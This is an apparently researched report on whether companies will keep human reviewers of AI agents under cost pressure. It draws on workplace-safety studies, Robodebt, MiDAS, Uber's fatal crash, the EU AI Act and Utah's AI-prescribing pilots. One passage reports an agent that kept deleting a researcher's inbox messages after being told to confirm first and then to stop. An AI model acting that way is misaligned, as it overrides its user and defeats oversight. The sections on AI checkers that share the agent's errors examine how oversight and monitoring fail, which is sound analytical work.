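Waymo can make this comparison because crashes are visible, US rules require companies to report them, there are good records of how often human drivers crash, and its cars drive enough miles to have a useful number of crashes. Serious crashes are much rarer. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries, a 95% reduction, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same 270 million miles. Over five million miles, cars no safer than human drivers would have about one such crash on average and about a one-in-three chance of having none, so a clean record would prove very little.

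Many business decisions are even harder to judge by their outcomes. A customer may accept an AI agent's refusal of a valid claim, and a rejected job applicant rarely learns whether the decision was fair. Neither mistake would generate a report the way a crash does. Unless people check some of these decisions, the company cannot measure the error rate. The Waymo case applies better to tasks such as matching invoices to orders, where a company handles thousands of cases and most mistakes eventually appear in the accounts.

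### Review that can earn its cost

A company can check a random sample of cases instead of all or none of them. Such sampling is especially good at finding correlated failures, in which one fault produces the same error in many cases. A company can't predict these failures from last year's average error rate.

If a software update made the claims agent misread a policy term in 2% of claims, the department, which handles about 4,000 claims a week, would make 80 bad decisions a week. At $5,000 each, they would cost $400,000. One full-time reviewer can spend ten minutes on each of 200 randomly chosen claims. A reviewer who notices only 40% of the errors in that sample would still have an 80% chance of finding at least one in the first week. Because the agent repeats the same error, even a fairly poor reviewer gets several chances to notice it. Those chances don't help if the error is so plausible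 that the reviewer misses it every time.

Sampling works less well for isolated errors, because the reviewer never sees most of them. For those, the company has to raise the catch rate on the cases that matter most. Giving reviewers better information can help, as in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, but the best screen there raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds. If one request in a hundred were unsafe, the extra time would cost roughly $70 for each additional unsafe request stopped, at the claims reviewers' pay. People using that screen also refused slightly more legitimate requests. At the same rate of unsafe requests, that would mean about 19 more wrong refusals for each additional unsafe request stopped, and these could easily cost more than the reviewers' time.

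Planting known errors among the real cases would measure the catch rate and might help keep people alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only one of 11. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that alertness fades fast and that an occasional planted error would do little to sustain it. Measuring the catch rate is easier. If the claims department planted 400 errors a year, it would know the rate to within about five percentage points. It would also have to avoid paying the fake claims its reviewers missed.

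Reviewers also need the power to stop the agent, because spotting an error doesn't always prevent it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and continued after being told to stop. One software worker interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then tried another approach, and the worker couldn't tell whether it was still within the intended limits.

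Reviewers who catch few errors still give customers someone who can explain a decision and answer for it. This has some value, but Green's objection applies here too, because it is unfair to hold reviewers responsible for errors they had no real chance of catching. The manager who decides how many cases they check and how long they get for each is a better person to hold responsible for them.

### AI systems that check AI systems

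An AI checker can read every claim for a fraction of a reviewer's salary, and it doesn't get bored. But automated checks don't always beat people as clearly as Anthropic's did. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action themselves blocked about 60% of these seven, and an automated reviewer blocked about 54%, a small difference for an experiment of this size.

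A third group set rules in advance for actions such as spending money or deleting files, and blocked only about 40% of these actions. Most of their rules required the agent to ask for permission, which they usually gave. Setting limits in advance can't save much reviewing or prevent much harm if people put off the actual decision until the agent asks.

Hossain and colleagues also tested an automated monitor that traces where each file's contents came from. It detected 89% of 120 violations. When they let it block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent completed fell from 43% to 5%, with a small loss of legitimate work. The monitor uses a record of what the agent did, not the agent's own description, so a misleading explanation can't affect its results.

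Many AI checkers are less independent than that, so the shared errors that Catalini and colleagues warn about could be costly. The claims agent makes 200 serious errors each year. A checker that catches 90% of the errors it can recognize would miss 20 if it could recognize them all. But if 60 of the errors come from a misreading that it shares with the agent, it would miss those 60 and 14 of the other 140, or 74 in total. A company that had tested the checker only on other kinds of error would still believe that it caught 90%.

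Having a model from another developer check the work may help, but not necessarily enough. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) had a model from a different family audit their AI agents' work, and the two largely agreed. They caution that agreement doesn't establish accuracy and that models from different families may still make similar errors. A high catch rate doesn't prove that a checker is good either, since it could achieve one by blocking everything. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a fairer test, in which an AI supervisor loses credit both for letting an agent make a mistake and for interfering with work that would have succeeded.

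Even with its blind spot, the checker in this example catches 63% of the agent's errors, more than the 39% of hidden defects that people fixed in the programming experiment. If the checker costs much less than five reviewers, it is hard to justify keeping all five. There is a much better case for keeping one, because a reviewer who samples 200 claims a week and notices 40% of the errors in them has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the 60 shared errors within a year. The company could then search the agent's records for the others and correct the misreading in both systems.

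## What cost pressure did to safety and human review in earlier cases

Companies had to decide how much to spend on preventing rare losses long before they could buy AI agents. Workplace safety is probably the best-studied example. Training, machine guards and supervisors cost money now, and the return is injuries that never happen, so a safety budget is hard to defend for the same reason a reviewer's salary is. Economists can measure the results because many US employers must record injuries and share the records with the government.

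### Earnings targets

A listed company's share price can fall sharply when it earns less than stock analysts forecast. eBay's fell 22% after the company missed a quarterly forecast by one cent. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) investigated whether safety suffers when managers try to avoid missing forecasts. They combined companies' financial results with injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. They compared firms that met or just beat the forecast with firms that missed it or beat it comfortably, because managers who strain to reach a target are more likely to end up just above it.

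OHS Insider's *new study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about one in 24 workers suffered an injury or illness at firms that met or just beat earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other firms. That is about 46 more cases at a company with 10,000 workers. *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), an article by Caskey and Ozel reposted by MEC&F Expert Engineers, puts the difference at 5–15% after controlling for other factors. The sample included 868 firms and had 35,350 observations, each covering one workplace in one year.

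CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), also by Caskey and Ozel, gives two likely reasons. Among firms that just reached their targets, injuries were higher where the firm had cut discretionary spending, which can include safety training and oversight, and where employees produced more. The researchers couldn't see safety budgets directly. A rush of orders may also have lifted some firms just past the forecast and tired out their workers, without any manager deciding to neglect safety.

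The difference was smaller in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and among firms with a lot of government contracts. In each setting, someone makes injuries more expensive or harder for managers to ignore.

### Shortages of cash and surges in demand

Debt can reduce what a company spends on safety because interest payments use up cash. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, linked injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 2002–2009 with companies' accounts. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's ratio of debt to assets was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries were related to debt in the two previous years but not to debt in the same year or later, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the borrowing.

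Bad management might still explain both a company's heavy borrowing and its worker injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons largely unrelated to safety. They compared injuries at the affected workplaces with those at similar, unaffected ones.

| Event | Affected workplaces | Estimated effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
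| 2004 US tax holiday for profits brought home from abroad | Parent company had foreign profits | 8.7% fewer injuries with more cash | The researchers had to estimate how much cash companies gained |
| Financial crisis of 2007–2008 | Parent company had a lot of debt due within a year | 11.9% more injuries with less cash | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Oil price swings, 2002–2009 | Non-oil workplaces of companies with an oil business | 8.4% fewer injuries with more cash | Only 150 affected workplaces, from 19 companies |

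These percentages are for a change in yearly cash flow equal to about 15% of a company's assets, which is large. The tax holiday and the crisis changed cash flow by less than a third of that, so they changed injuries by only about 2–4%. None of the three comparisons is convincing alone, but they share few weaknesses and all find an effect in the same direction.

Tax increases also take cash from companies. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) examined 13 increases and 20 cuts in US state corporate taxes. Injury rates rose by 6% in the year after an increase, or by 9.4% compared with workplaces just across the state border. Tax cuts had no similar effect. This suggests that companies may cut back on safety when they have less cash and not restore it when they have more, although injuries did fall after the 2004 tax holiday.

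Work can also become more dangerous when business is good. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied US mines that produced 16 metals between 1983 and 2015. World markets set their prices and a single mine can't influence them, so price changes work almost like an experiment. The estimates imply that a 10% price rise increases injuries per full-time worker by about 1.5% in the next quarter and safety violations by about 1.3%.

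When metal prices rise, an hour spent on training or maintenance costs a mine more in lost production, but the mine also has more cash to spend on safer equipment. Charles and colleagues separated the two effects by looking at mines whose owners also mined other metals. If the price of silver rises, the owner of a silver mine and a gold mine has more money to spend on both, but no new reason to hurry the gold miners. A 10% rise in the prices of an owner's other metals lowered a mine's injury rate by about 0.2%. More cash made mines slightly safer, but the incentive to produce more had a much larger effect in the opposite direction.

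A claims department could face the same temptation after a hailstorm. Thousands of customers are waiting and every claim held for review lengthens the queue, so the manager may suspend checks in the weeks when unusual claims are most common.

### Evidence that financial scrutiny improves safety

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injuries per employee fell by 11.1–15.0% after private-equity firms bought listed US companies, compared with similar workplaces under other owners. These firms might be expected to cut safety spending, because they often buy companies with a lot of borrowed money and aim to sell them at a profit. The improvement appeared in the second year after the buyout and lasted at least until the fourth. Inspectors also found fewer violations, so the decline in injuries probably wasn't just a change in what companies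 reported.

The acquired companies also cut jobs, but mostly at workplaces where injuries were already rare. Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more information and monitored operations more closely. Injuries fell less where the buyout involved more debt, which fits the earlier finding on borrowing. They fell more at companies that, before the buyout, were followed by many analysts and had shareholders who traded frequently. Cohn and colleagues suggest that escaping short-term scrutiny may have helped, though they call this speculative.

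Other researchers found that analysts improve safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, used 31,336 yearly workplace records from 2002–2011. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of analyst coverage was associated with 16.4% fewer injuries. When some companies lost analysts because brokerages closed or merged, for reasons unrelated to safety, injury rates at their workplaces rose to 33.2% above those at similar workplaces. That effect seems surprisingly large, so its direction is probably more reliable than its size.

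This finding may be compatible with Caskey and Ozel's. Bradley and colleagues controlled for whether a company was trying to meet analysts' forecasts and still found fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts. The same analyst can make accidents harder to hide by asking about them on a conference call, and give managers a reason to cut corners by issuing a forecast that the company is about to miss.

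It is less clear whether unsafe companies pay for their injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in the injury rate goes with a 6.1% fall in a company's market value. They put the cost to the company at roughly $99,000 per injury, but cautioned that this figure depends on many assumptions. If it is roughly right, managers who neglect safety often lose their shareholders money as well as harming their workers.

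*The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell and colleagues, 2020) followed more than 100,000 organizations in Oregon over 25 years and found that safe ones had lower odds of survival. According to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*, the study measured safety by workers' claims for disabling injuries, and organizations with claims survived up to 56% longer. The pattern was strongest among larger, older organizations. Those with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims.

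The researchers accounted for differences such as industry, growth and output per worker, but they couldn't tell from their data why organizations with injuries lasted longer. A company that runs its machines through a busy season, for example, might have both more customers and more accidents. Still, most of the team had expected safety to help companies survive, and the result is a good reason to doubt that competition will reliably drive out companies that spend less on preventing harm.

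### Which kinds of financial pressure do harm

A demand for profit does not seem to make work more dangerous by itself. Injuries fell under private-equity owners, even though they want high returns. Injuries rose when companies needed cash soon, had a near-term target to reach, or could earn more by producing faster. A stock-market listing may add to the risk. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) found that safety in US coal mines got worse under publicly traded owners, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most.

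For AI projects, the deadline for a return may therefore matter more than the demand for one. Managers have a strong reason to drop useful reviewers if they must show savings by the end of the quarter, particularly as finance chiefs already tend to trust only the first two years of a forecast, but little reason if ROI is measured over three years and includes the cost of errors. Avalara's finance leaders mostly described pressure to deploy agents quickly, which resembles the harmful demand for quick savings.

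The effects in these studies are fairly small, though. In the claims department example, removing all five reviewers raises serious errors from 60 a year to 200. A rise of 5–15%, like the one Caskey and Ozel found, would raise them to between 63 and 69. The injury studies mostly cover companies that trim their safety efforts, often without noticing, so they provide little evidence of how often companies abolish a safeguard altogether.

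### How far injuries resemble AI errors

Serious injuries, like serious AI errors, are rare. Cohn and Wardlaw note that the rarity of injuries makes the benefits of safety spending hard to quantify and the spending hard to justify to investors.

But injured workers usually know they are hurt, while many AI errors stay hidden. Employers also pay for part of the harm through insurance, lost work and higher wages for dangerous jobs, whereas an insurer that refuses valid claims may keep the money. If companies let safety decline even when injuries are visible and they pay for some of the harm, they could well be more careless about hidden errors that cost them nothing.

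The comparison exaggerates the danger in other ways. A guard on a saw prevents injuries whether or not anyone pays attention, while reviewers often miss a large share of errors, so removing reviewers may do less harm than removing guards. Faster production also exhausts people but not software. A company that automates a dangerous task removes the person who could get hurt.

Injuries also tend to happen one at a time, whereas a fault in an automated system can affect everyone whose case meets the same conditions. This happened in Australia and Michigan when governments automated decisions about benefits. Those two cases and Uber's self-driving tests are well known because they went badly. Many organizations have automated similar work without a scandal, so the three cases can show how savings lead to harm but not how often.

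### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits between 2015 and 2019, replaced human checking on a huge scale. It applied fixed rules and did not use anything like a modern AI agent. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the official inquiry's overview, which describes what the human checkers did before the scheme.

For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income people declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. Each year it picked about 20,000 of the mismatched files that were most likely to involve large overpayments. A compliance officer then read each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle it, required the employer to supply more specific pay information.

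Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old rate, staff would have needed 43 years to review them. The new system told people to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't respond, or just confirmed the total their employer had reported, the system divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period and calculated a debt from the result.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging the wages over the year's 26 fortnights would make it appear that the person had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they had truthfully reported earning nothing. They could then have to repay much of the benefit they had received, even though Australian law based entitlement on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

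Savings drove the change. The government expected A$1.7 billion over five years from the package that contained Robodebt. It expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion from the first 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 per review. The inquiry describes minimal human involvement as "critical to achieving the predicted savings". The compliance division's telephone number was deliberately left out of letters to recipients so that they would have to use the website.

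Most of the forecast savings were to come from collecting debts, not from cutting salaries. Removing people mattered because it let the department pursue hundreds of thousands of cases that it could not have afforded to examine by hand. But the forecast was based on the assumption that a mismatch was likely to be a debt. It also didn't account for officers having already reviewed the most promising files from those years and probably recovered most of the money. Because automation was cheap, a large number of poor cases looked worth pursuing.

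The department also moved the work of checking onto the recipients, and this work didn't appear in the budget. Recipients had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process.

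The old form of review would probably have caught most of these errors. An officer who asked the employer for the dates of employment would have seen that the person in the example had stopped working halfway through the year. But putting a person back into the process would not have been enough. In a manual version that the department ran in 2015, staff still relied on the tax figures if a recipient didn't respond, a rule that would have produced the same false debts at a slower rate.

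Many people noticed the problem. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. By September 2016 the system was sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files officers used to review in a year, and by that Christmas newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts. Members of an administrative tribunal set debts aside because averaging alone couldn't prove them. The government still kept using the system until November 2019.

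Part of the reason is that officials concealed what they knew. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet, and that another had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It also found that the proposal ministers approved didn't disclose the averaging or the legal obstacles to it. A better method for estimating savings would not have stopped this on its own, because ministers did not have this information.

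The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments give the finance department the assumptions and data behind forecast savings so that it can test them. For Robodebt, checking a random sample of a few hundred old files would have shown how many mismatches were real debts, and would have cost little compared with the billion-dollar savings forecast.

Recipients bore the loss first. Some paid money they didn't owe, some lost tax refunds, and many faced a 10% penalty. The inquiry describes families who received debt notices at Christmas and press reports of a young man's suicide. Taxpayers bore much of the financial loss later, when the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, wrote off debts totaling A$1.751 billion, and had to bring in many temporary staff to answer questions. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*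 also lists A$112 million in compensation, with more than half of those compensated getting less than A$300 each.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar mistake in October 2013, when it replaced an old computer system with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could accuse people of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The agency cut roughly a third of its staff around the same time.

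MiDAS looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported, and it too could spread a person's earnings evenly over weeks when they had not worked. It sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't answer in time, it could treat the silence as evidence of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

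The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, separating those MiDAS made alone from those in which an employee played some part.

| | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

If the automated findings had been wrong only 44% of the time, about 16,500 fewer people would have been falsely accused. Human involvement may not account for the whole gap, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. The table is still unusually direct evidence that people can prevent errors in a real system. It is also evidence that they can fail badly, since employees who saw a case only after the software had marked it as suspicious were involved in almost 10,000 wrong findings.

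It is harder to tell whether Michigan removed human review to save money. The staff cuts suggest that it did, and the agency also had a financial reason to find fraud because it collected the penalties. But the state needed to replace its old system anyway. Federal funding for running unemployment insurance also tends to fall when fewer people file claims, so the agency might have cut some of these jobs without MiDAS.

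In 2015, Michigan stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone. It refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. Refunds that came several years later covered only part of the harm to people who had gone bankrupt or lost their homes in the meantime. As in Australia, the errors harmed people before the agency that had saved money on checking had to pay for them.

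### Uber's test cars

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Until late 2017, Uber had put two employees in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other mainly recorded how the system performed. Uber then switched to a single operator, who had to do both jobs.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. At about 40 miles an hour, a car travels roughly 330 feet in 5.6 seconds, which is normally more than enough to stop. The operator had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

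The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing factor. Uber had done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works.

A second employee might have seen Herzberg or told the driver to put the phone away. But that employee's job involved looking at a screen, so they could also have missed her. Uber also had a cheaper safeguard. Cameras inside the cars recorded the drivers, but the company rarely checked the recordings. Watching a few minutes from each shift would probably have exposed a driver who regularly looked at a phone, without putting a second person in every car.

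The evidence that Uber made the change to save money is weaker than in the Australian case. Uber said the second employee handled data and wasn't there for safety. But using one operator per car halves the labor cost of each test mile, or lets the same staff test twice as many cars, so the company had an obvious financial reason to accept that explanation. If a job description lists only data entry, the second person looks unnecessary, even if they also keep a colleague alert.

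Herzberg died, and her family reached a private settlement with Uber. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two employees in each car again.

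## Laws, liability and approval rules that protect human oversight

People had already been hurt when Uber put a second employee back in its test cars and Michigan stopped using its computer alone to decide fraud cases. Some rules are meant to protect human review before anyone is hurt, either by making it a condition of using the system or by making the company pay for errors that would otherwise cost it nothing.

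### European law on automated decisions

If the law requires human review, the cost of using the agent includes reviewers' pay. The claims department could no longer choose the unchecked agent, with its counted return of $800,000 a year, and would have to compare the reviewed agent with the assistant. On cash alone, the reviewed agent would still return $500,000 more than the assistant. A legal duty can therefore protect reviewers without making companies any more likely to choose assistive tools.

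The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* requires developers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. Developers must also help them stay aware of automation bias. *Article 26* requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

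Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. Article 14 specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. Otherwise, organizations can organize their own resources for oversight, as activeMind.legal's *Article 26* shows. A company under cost pressure could keep one qualified reviewer where it needs five. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many teams assume that an organizational chart proves oversight. The law can then produce the empty kind of review that Green criticizes.

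The duties also will not apply until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. They cover a limited set of uses. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses. The Act's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so an agent that pays property claims may fall outside it.

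The delay matters for projects that pay back quickly. The agent in the first claims example earned back its cost in a year. A company that installed a similar high-risk system today could recover its money before the oversight duty began, and by then it might have lost the staff it would need to comply.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European law that already applies, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorizes them. In the first two cases, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on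 the score. The Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, which are still under negotiation according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Reviewing decisions only when customers ask costs much less than reviewing every case. If 1% of the claims department's 200,000 customers asked for a human review and each review took ten minutes, the work would take up about a fifth of one full-time job. The five reviewers in the example cost 25 times as much. But the customers who ask already suspect a mistake, so reviewing on request misses wrong decisions that customers accept as correct.

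### The second pilot in the cockpit

Aviation regulators put the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a person. Aircraft manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights would need fewer pilots. The change could go ahead only if flights were as safe as they are with two pilots in the cockpit.

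Researchers in the Netherlands and Germany studied the idea for EASA using interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. In their *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025), Rutten, Zon and Roelen conclude that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". A colleague in the next seat notices odd behavior, closing eyes or a change in skin color, and in one simulation, detecting an incapacitated pilot took 90 seconds on average. The monitoring equipment they reviewed was slower and less accurate than a colleague. A pilot who has just woken up may also think less clearly for up to 35 minutes, although their experiment found no effect on crews' performance.

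The researchers also could not find a full substitute for cross-checking, in which each pilot checks the other's decisions. In one simulated emergency, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion. Nobody corrected the mistake until the resting pilot returned and the two discussed the decision. A system can check predictable tasks, but choosing where to divert is less predictable because it depends on the weather, the fault and the airports within reach.

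Contractors wrote the report, and it does not bind EASA. But according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), the agency similarly concluded that it needs more research and new technology before it can recommend going ahead. Rutten and colleagues did not have details of all the systems manufacturers plan to use, so a better design might still pass.

The financial case was also weak. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training, and the researchers expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' flying hours. An estimate that counted only the savings from using fewer pilots would have left out these costs and the effect of the limits.

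In most offices, a manager has to show that a reviewer is worth the salary. Reversing that burden of proof everywhere would be expensive, because companies would have to keep reviewers who catch almost nothing until someone had proved this to a regulator. They might also keep people in jobs that software already does more safely. Reversing the burden makes the most sense where a single missed error can kill many people.

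### Utah's staged release of AI prescribing

Regulators can also let a company reduce human review in steps as evidence accumulates. In fall 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, which covers 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. In the second, the system issues prescriptions to 500 patients without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, physicians review a sample each week.

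The state's published rules for such pilots are stricter in some respects. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that two independent physicians must approve each prescription at first. A system can move to lighter review only if it agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time and misses no "hard stops", which are conditions, such as pregnancy, that require it to refuse a patient or call in a human. Later audits must cover at least 10% of each month's prescriptions.

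These conditions tie the company's savings to measured performance. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, a two-minute review costs $5, about the same as a month's subscription. Checking one prescription in ten cuts the average cost per prescription to 50 cents. The company therefore has a strong financial incentive for lighter review, but it has to produce good results first. A severe adverse event would end the saving, because it stops autonomous prescribing and brings back physician review of every case.

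An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, shows how much approval rates depend on how they are counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. The second figure is higher partly because a renewal needed approval from only one of the two physicians.

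Physicians also disagree with each other, so 91% is hard to interpret without a comparison. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to report disagreement between the AI and its reviewers alongside disagreement among humans. The State of Utah reported in slides that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed with each other. However, the early data came from Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

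Measurement can create pressure for less caution, too. When Doctronic's system declined to renew a prescription and passed the case to a physician, the physician considered this overly cautious 31% of the time. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients who need their medicine, but physicians would then see fewer of the doubtful cases. Utah says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by passing fewer cases to people, whereas many customer-service contracts give companies an incentive to do so.

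In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board, which would normally supervise such decisions, signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board wanted the pilot suspended and said it had learned of the program only after it was running. The state kept the pilot going and set up a joint working group with the board.

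### What a few hundred cases can reveal

Utah's early stages include enough patients to reveal common errors but far too few to reveal rare ones. If 500 patients receive prescriptions and none suffers serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about one in 170. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing a case among those 500 would be only 5%. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 patients.

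The hard-stop test has the same limitation. If 5% of 500 patients have a condition that should trigger a stop, the system faces only 25 real tests. It could pass all of them and still miss about one in nine such cases among later patients. Running several hundred invented difficult cases through the system would test this much better, and Utah says that outside organizations stress-test the safeguards.

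Doctronic's original agreement with Utah had a similar weakness. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) required physicians to check renewals in advance for the first 250 patients and afterward for the next 1,000. But the pilot covered 191 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average little more than one per drug. The state later required 250 prescriptions in each group of medications before that group could advance to the next stage, and removed two drugs from the list.

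Even permanent sampling will miss some rare harm. If Nolla's system treated 100,000 patients a year and seriously harmed ten, a 10% sample would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten, and the reviewer would still have to recognize the problem. Reports from patients and pharmacists are therefore important, but they help only if someone connects the harm to the prescription.

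Utah deals with rare harms mainly by limiting how bad they can be. Nolla's system can choose only among low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, and it cannot prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects. This seems sensible, because Utah can restrict what the system does without estimating how often it fails. But with these limits, good results with acne cream are weak evidence about whether a similar system could safely prescribe heart medication.

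### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm to other people, and insurance can turn that uncertain cost into a yearly premium. Suppose customers bore all the losses from the claims agent's serious errors, which would total $1 million a year without reviewers and $300,000 with them. If customers recovered all of that money and the insurer added 30% for its own costs and profit, removing the reviewers would save $400,000 in pay but raise the premium by $910,000. The finance department could then see the benefit of review in the premium instead of having to estimate the losses it prevented.

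This depends on customers recovering their losses. If they recovered only 30%, the premium would rise by $273,000, and the company would save money by cutting the reviewers. It would keep them only if customers recovered more than about 44%. It also depends on the insurer knowing whether anyone reviews the agent's decisions. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, insurance weakens the incentive to check.

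Utah uses both tools. Its agreements with companies preserve patients' right to sue, and a company must have malpractice insurance that covers AI, or be able to cover such losses itself, before it enrolls anyone. Every prescription also goes out under a physician's license, so a physician whose career is at stake has a reason to insist on good checks. In the sampling stage, though, that physician may never have seen most of the prescriptions.

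The US Congress is considering a wider rule. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The developer would bear the cost, but the company using the model usually decides how many reviewers to employ. Developers might respond by building in better records and safeguards, or by requiring customers to keep people in charge of certain actions. It is unclear whether a misread insurance policy would count as an unintended action.

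Some insurers would rather not cover these risks. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered clauses they can add to general liability policies to exclude harm caused by generative AI. Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because thousands of customers may use the same model and suffer the same failure at once. A wealthy company without cover has more reason to be careful, since it would pay for any harm itself. But without a premium, its business case lacks a figure for that risk. A small company might go bankrupt after a large loss, so it has less reason to spend money on preventing one.

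Catalini and colleagues expect some companies to take on this risk by selling AI output with a guarantee, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". A guarantor would need to know how often the system fails, so it would have a direct interest in paying for checks. This remains a proposal, and it would work best for errors that are eventually discovered. Catalini and colleagues also want governments to fund tools and reference data for checking AI, since many companies could share them.

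### Financial-reporting controls

Accounting rules protect some human checks. Managers of companies listed in the United States must assess every year whether their controls would prevent or catch significant errors in the accounts, and outside auditors also test the controls at larger companies. If one of these controls is an employee's approval of invoices, a company that wants to drop it must show that another control would prevent or catch the same errors. The cost of doing so reduces the saving from eliminating the employee's job.

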